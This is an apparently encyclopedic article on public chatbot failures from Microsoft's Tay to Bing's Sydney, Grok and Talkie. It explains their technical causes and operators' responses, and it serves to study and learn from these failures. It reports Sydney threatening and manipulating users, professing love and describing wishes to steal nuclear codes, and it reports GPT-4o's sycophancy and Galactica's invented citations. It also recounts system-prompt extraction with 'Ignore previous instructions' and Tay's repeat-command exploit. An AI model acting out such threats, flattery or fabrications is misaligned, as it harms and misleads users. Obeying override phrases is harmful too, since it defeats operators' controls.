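# Public misbehavior of deployed chatbots, from Tay to Grok

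## What a chatbot incident is and which part of the system can fail

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. Companies offer chatbots as general assistants, search tools, customer service agents and companions, and since 2016 a number of them have made news by producing racist, threatening, false or sexualized output. One of the earliest and most cited cases is Microsoft's Tay, which appeared on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft removed it within 24 hours because of its racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets, according to *Incident 6* in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms that involve AI. In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie, a companion app with 11 million monthly users, from the App Store after reports that the app's characters had sent sexually inappropriate messages to children, according to *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot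 from App Store* (Sorace, 2026).

### What counts as an incident

A chatbot incident is an episode in which output from a chatbot open to the public became public knowledge and embarrassed the operator or harmed someone. The operator is the company that runs the chatbot as a product, sets its instructions and limits, and decides where it appears. It may have built the underlying AI itself, as xAI did for Grok, or bought it from a developer. This definition excludes harm that develops in private between a single user and a chatbot, and errors by software agents that act on their own. The line between private harm and a chatbot incident is not sharp. Air Canada's website chatbot misled one customer about a refund, but the case counts as an incident because he took the airline to a tribunal and the ruling drew attention far beyond Canada.

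The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses the word "incident" only for events that lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's explanation of its terms, uses "hazard" when the harm is only potential. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) also accept alleged harm and near harm, and they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Under their rules, a wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually just a product error. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of documented chatbot failures, counts any failure that could damage the operator's reputation, finances or legal position, provided that credible evidence of the conversation is public.

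The choice of definition matters for cases such as the evening in February 2024 when ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, answered users in gibberish. Under the OECD's definition, this would count as an incident only if the gibberish had hurt someone. It would count under Le Jeune and colleagues' definition and under the one above. But a definition that relies on publicity can skew which incidents are counted. Le Jeune and colleagues found that damage to reputation was the main harm in almost 90% of their incidents, and they suspect this was partly because they relied on public reports. Slightly wrong tax advice given to thousands of people may never become public, because people are less likely to share it than a screenshot of a bigoted reply.

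### How a chatbot produces a reply

Suppose that a garden shop runs a chatbot and a customer types: "I bought a mower five weeks ago. Can I return it?"

A developer trains the large language model behind a chatbot long before a user sends it a message. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large corpus of text. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the actual next token more probable. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so a p of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 and a p of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The penalty doesn't measure truth or decency, so if the corpus contains hundreds of forum jokes about running mowers on cooking oil, "cooking oil" becomes a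 likely continuation of text about mower fuel.

Such varied text also teaches the model to write like many kinds of speaker. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining leaves a model able to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A persona here is the character a chatbot presents, meaning its name, tone and apparent attitudes. In a shorter summary, Anthropic, the AI company where all three work, said it was confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it fully explains their behavior or will hold for models with longer and more intensive later training.

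That later training is called post-training, or tuning. Often people rate or compare sample replies, and the developer adjusts the model toward the replies that score well. The model then produces more of whatever the raters reward, including things nobody meant to reward. Raters tend to like agreement, which can lead to sycophancy, meaning that the model flatters or agrees with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. For example, if a customer writes "Five weeks is fine for a return, right?", a shop's chatbot might say yes even though the limit is thirty days.

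The software places a system prompt before the customer's question. These are standing instructions that the operator wrote and the customer normally never sees. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), they can cause trouble by leaving out something the model needs or by pushing it toward behavior the operator did not foresee. For example, if the garden shop wrote "mention the spring sale whenever a customer sounds unhappy", the chatbot might send a discount code to a man who reports that the mower has cut his foot.

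The next part is the earlier turns of the conversation. In the basic design, the model keeps no memory between replies, so the software sends it the whole transcript each time. The context is everything the model receives, including the system prompt and the transcript. As a conversation grows, the user's words and the chatbot's own replies fill more of the context, and the model may continue in their style. This can lead to persona drift, a gradual move away from the intended character. For example, if a customer spends two hours coaxing the shop's assistant into playing a gloomy poet, it may answer a question about the mower in that character's voice.

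Many chatbots also use retrieval, which fetches web pages, posts or files and adds them to the context. If a store's chatbot fetches last year's returns page, it can tell customers they have sixty days to return an item when the limit is now thirty, even though the model is working correctly. The risk of fetching unreliable pages is greater in a data void, a query for which so little serious writing exists that jokes or fringe pages rank first. Fetched pages can also contain planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection.

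The model then writes the reply one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities and adds it to the context. This repeats until the reply is complete. Suppose that after the words "You can return it within" the model gives "thirty" a probability of 0.90, "sixty" 0.08 and "ninety" 0.02. About one customer in fifty would then read "ninety". Operators can make the probabilities more or less even with a setting called temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 2 the chance of "ninety" rises from 2% to about 10%. Even very rare replies matter at scale, since a reply with odds of one in a million would appear about ten times a day in a product that sends ten million replies daily. The drawing step can also malfunction.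 OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced the gibberish of February 2024 to a bug in this step. In certain hardware configurations, it reported, the model chose slightly wrong numbers, and the words they stood for made no sense together.

The false "ninety" is a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or invented and that no source supports. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates hallucinations that contradict the text the model was given from those that contradict its training data or the world, and lists causes in the data, the model and the prompt. The word therefore describes a result without identifying which step went wrong.

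Before the customer sees the draft, it may pass through a guardrail, a filter or rule outside the model that blocks or changes what goes in or comes out. Guardrails can block harmless text and miss harmful text. One that scans for insults might remove the shop's recommendation of a hoe but allow a polite, dangerous suggestion about clearing a jammed blade. Le Jeune and colleagues ran ten moderation systems over the conversations they had collected to see how many failures such tools would have caught, and concluded that a significant gap remained.

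The last part that can fail is the display, which is easy to overlook. If the shop's chat window cuts off replies after eighty characters, the customer reads that he can return the mower but doesn't see the words "unless the engine has run".

All of these parts can work as designed and still produce a scandal. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) traces failures beyond the model to data pipelines, deployment, human oversight and company decisions. If a shop's written content rules allow its chatbot to flirt with customers of any age, the chatbot will flirt with children even though the software has no bug. A missing limit, such as the lack of an age check, has the same effect. The term alignment needs care here because it covers both how far an AI system does what its developers intend and how far it does what is good for people, and this chatbot does only the first.

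### Finding the step that failed

Studies differ widely on where faults lie. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune and colleagues attributed 76% of incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to intentional abuse by users and 9% to technical flaws. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorts 150 production failures by component and finds a nearly even spread: 38 in retrieval, 31 in text generation, 29 in connected tools, 28 in the code that coordinates the steps and 24 in the connections between components. Part of the difference comes from how the cases were selected. The 150 cases all involved systems with at least two interacting AI components and a documented root cause, and they are mostly engineering faults that never made the news. *RealHarm* draws on public conversations, which seldom reveal how the system worked internally, and an outsider who has only a screenshot may well blame the model.

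Faults can also combine. About 8% of the 150 failures were hallucinations under noisy context, caused partly by poor input and partly by the model making things up.

Ezell and colleagues distinguish system factors from contextual factors. System factors, such as training data, tuning and the system prompt, stay the same from one conversation to the next, while contextual factors include the user's request or a fetched page. A recent change to the system is the likely cause when strange replies appear in thousands of unrelated conversations on one day, and the context is the likely cause when they appear only after a hundred turns with one user. It also matters who supplied the context, because some users set out to obtain bad output (provoked output), while other bad output appears in ordinary use.

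The public rarely sees the prompts, logs and change histories needed to establish what caused an incident, and incident databases work mostly from news reports, which lack them. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. Classifiers working from public information attributed the remarks to "distributional bias", but only internal records could show whether, say, instructions to human raters had skewed the chatbot's tuning. Developers can be unsure too. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. Most published explanations of chatbot incidents rest on the operator's own statement, which outsiders usually cannot check.

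### Earlier bots worked differently

The account above does not fit Tay, which Microsoft released a year before researchers published the transformer, the network design used in today's large language models. Fortune (2016) reported at Tay's launch that Microsoft had trained it on anonymized public data, that it would get smarter as more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its speech to each person. Users' messages could therefore change what Tay wrote later.

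In a typical chatbot today, a user's message enters the context of that user's own conversation and does not change the model's parameters unless the developer later trains on it. Retrieval has partly restored the older way for one user's words to reach others, because a chatbot that fetches public posts can repeat to one person what another wrote an hour earlier.

### The main cases by date

Atherton and McGregor date an incident by the harmful event and treat a later lawsuit or regulator's notice as a further report on the same event. Air Canada's case therefore appears under 2022, although the tribunal ruled in 2024, as Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha recount in *No, you can't blame your chatbot*. Several other entries rest on secondary accounts, chiefly *Not just bugs*, an overview by the digital-policy news service Digital Watch. The account of Grok's sexualized images comes from Cuthbertson's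 *Apple removes AI chatbot after inappropriate messages to children*, and the hours of the ChatGPT fault come from Gizmodo. If someone other than the operator acted, the entry names them.

| Date | Product | Output | Early response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Tay (Microsoft) | Racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets | Microsoft removed the bot within 24 hours | AI Incident Database |
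| 2017 | Xiaoice (Microsoft) | Criticism of the Chinese government | Reported withdrawal from a Chinese messaging app | Digital Watch |
| 2022 | BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | Attacks on Meta's chief executive; claim that Donald Trump was still president | Meta issued a disclaimer about offensive replies | Digital Watch |
| 2022 | Galactica (Meta) | Invented scientific facts | Meta soon withdrew the model | Digital Watch |
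| Late 2022 | Air Canada's website chatbot | Wrong advice on bereavement fares | The airline refused the refund | Durman and colleagues |
| Early 2023 | Bing Chat, "Sydney" (Microsoft) | Declarations of love; accusations against users | Microsoft limited session length and tightened filters | Digital Watch |
| February 2024 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Gibberish | OpenAI posted a notice that evening and reported a fix the next morning | Gizmodo |
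| April 2025 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Excessive flattery | OpenAI published an account of the update | Ezell and colleagues |
| May 2025 | Grok (xAI) | Claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | xAI issued a statement | Ezell and colleagues |
| July 2025 | Grok (xAI) | Antisemitic tropes and conspiracy theories | xAI reportedly returned to an earlier version | Digital Watch |
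| 2026 | Grok (xAI) | Sexualized images of women and children | Governments condemned the chatbot | Cuthbertson |
| November 2026 | Talkie (MiniMax) | Reported sexual messages to children | Apple removed the app from its App Store | Sorace |

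## Learning from users and raw text: Tay, BabyQ, Lee Luda, BlenderBot 3, Galactica

A chatbot can repeat other people's offensive sentences for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. The simplest is repetition on command, in which a user types a sentence and the program posts it back unchanged. An engineer can remove a repeat command in an afternoon. In live adaptation, the program stores what users write and reuses it with other people, so a hostile crowd can alter its replies within hours. Such a program needs a check on everything it takes in. Training on a stored corpus happens before release, when the developer builds the model, or a library of ready replies, from text that strangers wrote, perhaps years earlier. If the corpus is bad, the developer may have to rebuild the product.

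Live adaptation does the most damage on rare topics. Suppose the garden shop's bot picks its replies at random from everything customers have said on a subject, and it has stored 5,000 remarks about mower oil and 20 about a rival shop. If pranksters add 80 copies of one insult to each set, the insult appears in about 1.6% of replies about oil and 80% of replies about the rival.

Bots in small projects had picked up racist language from users before 2016. NDTV's list of earlier bots that had turned racist included Anthony Garvan's *Bot or Not?* (2014), a game that paired players at random and asked them to guess whether their partner was a person or a program. The program learned from earlier conversations, and its replies became racist after the game spread on Reddit. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) quotes another developer, whose learning bot turned "casually racist" a day or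 two after activation. Based on the logs, the cause appeared to be one especially vitriolic user. The developer left the bot running, and some months later it still made racist remarks, but less often.

### Xiaoice's success and Tay's design

Microsoft had some reason to expect better from Tay, because a similar bot, Xiaoice, was already popular in China. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, put Xiaoice's users at some 40 million in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the apology he published two days after Tay's launch. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) gives 20 million registered users and more than 10 billion conversations. All of these figures come from Microsoft.

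Xiaoice relied on stored conversations. According to Neff and Nagy, both Xiaoice and Tay could search a store of "conversation scenarios" and rank possible answers in real time. People discuss common topics such as the weather in a limited number of ways, and the Xiaoice team claimed that its known scenarios covered 51% of common human conversations. The team also gave Xiaoice firm opinions and made it capricious, on the theory that people want more from a chat than efficiency.

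Tay had the profile of an American woman aged 18 to 24. It told jokes, shared horoscopes and commented on selfies. Microsoft said, according to the blogger Hobson, that its team had cleaned and filtered the public data used to build Tay and added material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Tay was also meant to learn from its conversations.

Xiaoice talked with users on Chinese networks that Neff and Nagy describe as less public than Twitter, where Tay replied to strangers and anyone could screenshot its answers. Microsoft took Tay offline sixteen hours after launch. The Verge, in a report archived by the AI Incident Database, counted more than 96,000 tweets, or about a hundred a minute. Neff and Nagy found about 93,000 when they looked at the account a month later. Microsoft had been deleting offensive tweets, which may explain some of the difference.

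### Copied tweets and composed ones

If a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay posted whatever text came next. Exploring Possibility Space reconstructs how people found this out. A thread about Tay opened at 11:00 on launch day on the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous and deliberately offensive forum. Its members baited the bot more or less at random for almost six hours, but the reconstruction found no sign that this had changed it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the command, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan.

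The blog's author guessed that a developer had added the command for testing and nobody had removed it. After a reader mentioned the chatroom bots of the 1990s, the author found the same phrase in the published rules of ALICE, a bot of that generation. Fortune noted that older bots such as SmarterChild repeated users' statements to keep them talking.

Tay copied many of its nastiest tweets from other users, The Verge found when it searched the account. The Guardian attributed most of the inflammatory statements to copying. But some came from Tay itself. In an otherwise bland conversation, one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When a reporter for MIT Technology Review mentioned having asked Tay to choose between Katy Perry and Taylor Swift, Tay replied with a tweet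 accusing Swift of rape. When another user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up.

These replies look like word association. The blog's author remarked that Tay could just as easily have said that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity, and that readers overlook such errors when the result is harmless. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* explains the Holocaust reply similarly, saying that Tay could identify "Holocaust" as a noun and find associated words in its training material and later conversations, but had no grasp of the event.

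Many retellings say Tay misbehaved mainly because it learned from users during conversations. O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, a chapter on the security of language models, says Tay internalized some of the abuse users sent it. The blog's author first made a similar claim, that text users entered through the command became material for later replies, but he withdrew it after searching for examples and finding none. He could search only tweets that survived in caches and screenshots, so his search cannot rule out adaptation, but nobody else has produced a clear example either. An anonymous commenter on the blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it a search engine with no AI in it. That is unverified, though it fits Neff and Nagy's description of stored scenarios. Only Microsoft's logs could settle the question, and Lee's apology includes nothing from them.

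### Microsoft's account and its critics

Microsoft first attributed the inappropriate replies to the bot's learning, in an emailed statement that Snopes (2016) reproduced. In his later apology, Lee instead described "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" on a vulnerability he did not name. He wrote that Microsoft had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay, but had made a critical oversight for this specific attack. He took full responsibility for the oversight.

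The word "coordinated" fits the late afternoon of 23 March, when people on 4chan shared working instructions, but not the replies about Gervais or Swift. The attack took no skill beyond typing three words. A year earlier, the website Gawker had played a similar prank on Coca-Cola, getting the company's automated Twitter campaign to post lines from *Mein Kampf*.

Several critics thought Microsoft should have foreseen Tay's misbehavior. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the AI ethics researcher Bryson (2016) wrote that Tay fell short of the established state of the art, though she gave Microsoft credit for owning the mistake. The designer Caroline Sinders, whom Neff and Nagy quote, said it is a design flaw if people can teach a bot to be racist, and a worse one on a platform with a history of harassment of women. The blog Ftrain (2016) attributed the failure to a habit across machine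 learning of forgetting that data comes from a deeply flawed world.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that Tay's vulnerability is common to all learning software, which they define as any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. They argue that ordinary software is fixed at release and somebody understands it well enough to trace an error to its cause. Nobody understands learning software that well, in their view, so its developer should expect surprises and owes the public extra care.

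Their argument is strongest against live adaptation, but that is the explanation with the least evidence in Tay's case. If most of the damage came from the repeat command, the failure was foreseeable because a tester with a list of the bot's fixed commands would have found it before launch. The blog's author reached that view and called poor quality control the root cause, though he admitted that he had no access to Tay's code or test results.

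Miller and colleagues also held that Microsoft staff should have watched Tay's output on its first day, and that the public would then have seen none of the offensive behavior. That would be true only if someone had approved each tweet before it appeared. At a hundred tweets a minute, with twenty seconds to check each one, Microsoft would have needed more than thirty people reading at once. It could have slowed the bot down, since an experiment has no obvious need for 96,000 public replies on its first day.

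Filters were a simpler precaution. MIT Technology Review reported the analyst Azeem Azhar's advice that Tay should have refused to respond to words such as "Holocaust" and "genocide", or given a canned answer. Tay did have canned answers on other subjects, including one that rejected Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game business. That safeguard apparently did not cover Zoe Quinn, one of the campaign's main targets, whom Tay described with expletives.

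Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put it back online during testing. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay posted about smoking drugs in front of the police and then began replying to itself. It posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Each post mentioned Tay's own account name and so triggered another, with no trolls involved and no limit on the rate. Microsoft made the account private.

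Tay's successor, Zo, appeared that December on the messaging app Kik. A Wired headline called Zo a censored version of Tay, and in 2018 Quartz judged it even worse than the racist Tay. The AI Incident Database lists both articles in its entry on Tay.

### BabyQ and a different kind of offence

Xiaoice had a good record in China until the summer of 2017. Tencent was then offering Xiaoice and a second chatbot, BabyQ, to group chats on its messaging service QQ. The Beijing company Turing Robot had helped develop BabyQ. In August, Reuters reported that BabyQ had answered "no" when a user asked whether it loved the Communist Party. In another exchange, which Reuters could not verify, a user wrote "Long live the Communist Party!" and BabyQ asked whether such a corrupt and useless party could live long. According to a screenshot, Xiaoice said its China dream was to go to America.

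Tencent removed both bots from QQ and gave no detailed reason. A few days later, Reuters tried BabyQ on Turing Robot's own site. The bot answered questions about the party by suggesting a change of subject, and it also deflected questions about Taiwan and the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Somebody had retuned it or added a rule to intercept such questions. Neither company explained where the original answers came from, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether they came from stored text or live adaptation. A bot built from online conversations may well pick up irreverence about officials, but this is a guess.

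Neff and Nagy wrote in 2016 that functionally similar code became a "racist sociopath" among American users and behaved well in China. The events of 2017 complicate that contrast, because Xiaoice could also embarrass its operator when the subject was the government rather than race. A filter for slurs or threats would not have caught BabyQ's "no", which insulted no group and endangered no one. The OECD's definition of an incident would exclude it too, since it requires actual harm. It was still a serious failure for Tencent because it offended the government that licenses the company's services.

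The Chinese government later wrote this expectation into law. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold core socialist values and forbid output that incites people to subvert state power. The repaired BabyQ was aligned with its operator's wishes, but not necessarily with the interests of the people talking to it.

### Lee Luda and the private messages

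Lee Luda shows that a stored corpus can make a chatbot misbehave even without live adaptation. Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, released it on Facebook Messenger in late December 2020 as a cheerful 20-year-old university student. About 750,000 people talked to it in its first three weeks. Users on some forums traded tips for drawing it into sexual talk. Others posted screenshots in which it called lesbians creepy and said it hated them, or made hostile remarks about Black and disabled people. Then people noticed that its replies sometimes contained what looked like real names and home addresses. Scatter Lab apologized and suspended the service in January 2021.

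The addresses came from KakaoTalk, the messaging app that most South Koreans use. Scatter Lab ran another app, Science of Love, which estimated how much a user's partner liked them from chats the user uploaded. The partners had not consented to any use of their messages. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people to develop Luda, without removing or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses they contained. The company had also assembled a library of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, from which Luda chose its replies.

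This design explains both scandals. A model that writes its own sentences may blend its sources or, more rarely, copy one word for word. Luda copied one nearly every time, because its replies were sentences that real women had typed to people they knew. Users who baited Luda were choosing which of those sentences it sent. Scatter Lab had tried to remove names automatically, but software has trouble recognizing a nickname or street name in a casual remark as personal data.

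In April 2021 the commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $92,000. Science of Love's privacy policy had mentioned using data to develop new services, but the commission ruled that this did not amount to users' consent to having their conversations used to build a chatbot. It also found that the company had collected data from children under 14 without their parents' consent, and had posted sample conversations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with some names and places still in them. The fine did not cover the chatbot's slurs, because South Korean privacy law let the commission regulate where the text came from but not what the chatbot did with it.

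Scatter Lab relaunched Luda in October 2022. The company said the new version generated its replies instead of picking them from real people's messages, and it added measures against users who kept sending abuse. Replacing the corpus and the method of replying was a much bigger change than Microsoft would have needed to make to disable Tay's "repeat after me" feature.

### Meta's demos and the case for leaving them up

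By 2022 researchers had replaced libraries of stored replies with the large language models described in the previous section. Meta released two of these models as public demonstrations that year, and treated the two very differently when they misbehaved.

BlenderBot 3 opened to adults in the United States on 5 August. Meta built it on OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters whose documentation warned of a high propensity to produce toxic language, even after a fairly innocuous prompt. For each reply, the system could write a web search query, select a useful passage from the results and use notes about the user from earlier in the conversation. Within days it had told a BBC reporter that Meta exploits people for money. It told a Wall Street Journal reporter that Donald Trump was still president, an error a model can easily make when it learned from old text or retrieves an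 old page.

Users could mark a reply as good or bad and give a reason, and Meta planned to train later versions on these marks. Malicious users could corrupt this delayed training just as they could corrupt live learning. A companion paper from Meta, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju et al., 2022), compared ways of training on feedback from a mixture of helpful people and trolls. Methods that judged a user's whole record worked best, because someone who sends one malicious label tends to send others. These methods need time to build a history for each user, and Tay was online for only 16 hours.

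Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online. It reported that a quarter of participants had given feedback on 260,000 bot messages, flagging 0.11% as inappropriate (roughly 290 replies), 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off topic. The figure for inappropriate replies is useful but uncertain, because it relies on volunteers, and a user who has just coaxed the bot into saying something vile has little reason to report it. The low rate did not protect Meta, since a few screenshots were enough for a news story.

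Meta trained Galactica on 106 billion tokens of text that should have been as clean as any. More than four fifths came from scientific papers, and most of the rest came from textbooks, encyclopedias and code. Meta put the model online on 15 November 2022 as a tool for summarizing research, writing encyclopedia articles and suggesting citations. Users soon had it write an article on the history of bears in space and invent papers that it attributed to real scientists. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tested it on subjects he knew and reported that its answers were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. Meta took the demo down on its third day.

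A cleaner corpus did not prevent made-up citations, because the model had learned the form of a citation along with its content. It could combine a likely author with a likely title and cite a paper that nobody wrote. Curating a corpus can remove slurs from what a model learns, but it does not give the model a way to check whether a sentence is true.

The withdrawal divided researchers. Black thought the demo was dangerous because confident false science could slip into real papers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people could no longer have fun by casually misusing it. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, had earlier defended the BlenderBot demo, conceding that the offensive replies were painful to see but arguing that public trials were needed to close the gap between research systems and robust products. Lee had made nearly the same argument after Tay,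 writing that doing AI right takes repeated trials with many people, often in public.

Lee and Pineau have a point that public demos can reveal flaws that closed tests don't. Within hours or days, users got Galactica to write about bears in space and found Tay's "repeat after me" command. The developers' own tests had missed these problems or let them through. But the people whom a chatbot insults or misleads, or whose private information it leaks, didn't volunteer for the test, and Miller and colleagues would restrict such trials for that reason. BlenderBot 3 came closer to meeting their objection than Galactica did, because its users had to be adults, accept a warning about offensive and untrue replies, and agree not to provoke them.

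Researchers could still download Galactica after its demo came down. Thirteen days after the takedown, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented references, and kept it online.

### Fixed models

ChatGPT and its competitors do not learn live from their users, which restores some of what Miller and colleagues found lacking in learning software. Engineers can test one fixed version on thousands of hostile prompts before release, repeat a user's conversation to reproduce a failure, and go back to the previous version if the new one misbehaves. They still cannot read the parameters as a programmer reads code, so they can often show when a fault began without being able to explain it. User feedback can also still cause widespread harm, as it did with the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flattering. That update drew partly on users' ratings, and it reached everyone at once because all users shared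 the new version.

A model whose parameters are fixed after training keeps whatever it learned from its training text, as Galactica did. It also falls out of date, so operators now fetch fresh text from the web, as Meta did with BlenderBot 3. One person's words can still reach another through that text. In 2025, xAI's Grok copied the tone of the posts around it without any change to its parameters.

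## Long conversations and a changing persona: Bing Chat's Sydney

A chatbot that doesn't learn from its users can still change character during a conversation. Bing Chat, which Microsoft released seven years after Tay, ran on a fixed language model from OpenAI. Yet within ten days of its release, it had threatened a student, accused a reporter of murder and told a newspaper columnist to leave his wife. People who opened a new chat generally got a polite search assistant again.

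### Ten days in February 2023

Microsoft opened a preview of the new Bing on 7 February 2023, calling it an AI copilot for the web (Microsoft, 2023). The search engine now had a chat window, with a chatbot that could search the web and draw on the results. More than a million people joined the waiting list in the first 48 hours, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*.

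The system prompt leaked almost at once. Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got the chatbot to print it on 8 February, and Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, posted a copy the next day. Commands such as "Ignore previous instructions" were enough. The prompt included the chatbot's internal code name, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing that name. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the text was genuine.

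Over the following week testers posted stranger conversations. Fortune (2023) reported that Bing Chat told some of them the year was 2022 and, when they corrected it, that they should change their attitude. On 14 February von Hagen shared its reply to a question about himself. Bing Chat had searched the web, found his post about its rules, and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It added that "my rules are more important than not harming you". After the Associated Press had covered the chatbot's mistakes, Bing Chat accused one of the agency's reporters, in a conversation, of a murder in the 1990s on evidence that was flimsy or made up.

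Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, tried to reproduce von Hagen's result and at first couldn't. When he asked about the same student and post, Bing Chat described the student as friendly and intelligent and said it would never seek revenge. Thompson then started a new session, sympathized with Sydney, and asked what an AI opposite to it would do to Liu. Over about two hours, the chatbot invented a vengeful AI called Venom and a freer version of itself called Riley. In a later exchange, when Thompson refused to apologize for calling it a girl, it told him that he was not a good person and that it would block him.

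In the best-known conversation, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to Bing Chat for two hours on the evening of 14 February. In his account, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), he acknowledged pushing it out of its comfort zone. The chatbot declined to confirm its code name and wrote that it felt good about its rules. Roose then raised Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a person that is repressed, and asked the chatbot to describe its own. It wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. When he asked about more extreme acts, it described engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, and a safety filter deleted the message moments later.

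After about an hour, Bing Chat told Roose that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. When Roose answered that he was happily married, the chatbot insisted that he and his wife did not love each other and had just had a boring Valentine's Day dinner. He asked for help buying a rake, to see whether it would act as a search assistant again. It gave him sensible advice with links, then went back to asking for his love.

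### Earlier complaints from India

Users had met a similar character months before the launch. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, someone in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had turned rude after being compared with a robot called Sofia. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot replied, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023) could not confirm that the exchange was authentic but noted that it closely resembled the February transcripts. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about language models, saw in it the same arguing and gaslighting, and an obsession with a fictional battle between the chatbot's creator and "Sophia".

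Microsoft said it had begun testing a chat feature called Sydney, based on earlier models, in India in late 2020. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, wrote after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team had missed some cases (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*). One forum user had asked Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The support agent who handled the complaints seemed not to know what the product was.

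Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that conversations like his "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may be right, but if the forum posts are genuine, Microsoft's tests outside the lab had already revealed the problem, and the reports never reached anyone who could act on them. Matsakis also faulted Microsoft for launching the product without disclosing the Indian tests or what it had learned from them.

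### Microsoft's diagnosis and repairs

On 15 February, the day before Roose's column appeared, Microsoft published its explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the lessons of the first week. The Bing team wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or lead it to answer in a tone they had not designed. They said this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model at times reflected the tone of the person asking. The team thought most people would never see this, because it took a lot of prompting.

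Very long conversations with Bing Chat were rare. A Microsoft spokesperson said that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages and about 1% had 50 or more (Prakash, 2023, *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*). But at a million conversations a day, 1% would be 10,000 very long ones, and a handful of them reaching journalists was enough to attract press coverage.

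On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the model's context. The chatbot also stopped answering personal questions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, even "How are you?" now led it to say that it preferred not to continue the conversation.

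Many users disliked the new version, and Microsoft loosened the limits within days. On 21 February it allowed six turns a session and 60 a day and promised to bring back longer chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. About a week later Microsoft added a turn counter and three tone settings: Precise for short answers close to search results, Creative for longer ones, and Balanced in between. It also said it had changed some behaviors that made replies seem defensive or adversarial. By 8 March the limits were 10 turns a session and 120 a day, according to Digital Trends.

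Microsoft's diagnosis fits Roose's two-hour conversation much better than von Hagen's. Von Hagen asked Bing Chat what it thought of him, and its hostile answer drew on a web search. A turn limit would do little to prevent a reply that depends on what the search returns.

### How a conversation can change a character

Both of Microsoft's reasons apply because the model bases each reply on the whole transcript, including its own earlier replies. In pretraining, it learned that a speaker in a text usually keeps sounding like the same person. Post-training makes the helpful Assistant by far the most likely speaker at the start of a chat, but every reply that is slightly out of character stays in the transcript as evidence that the speaker is someone else.

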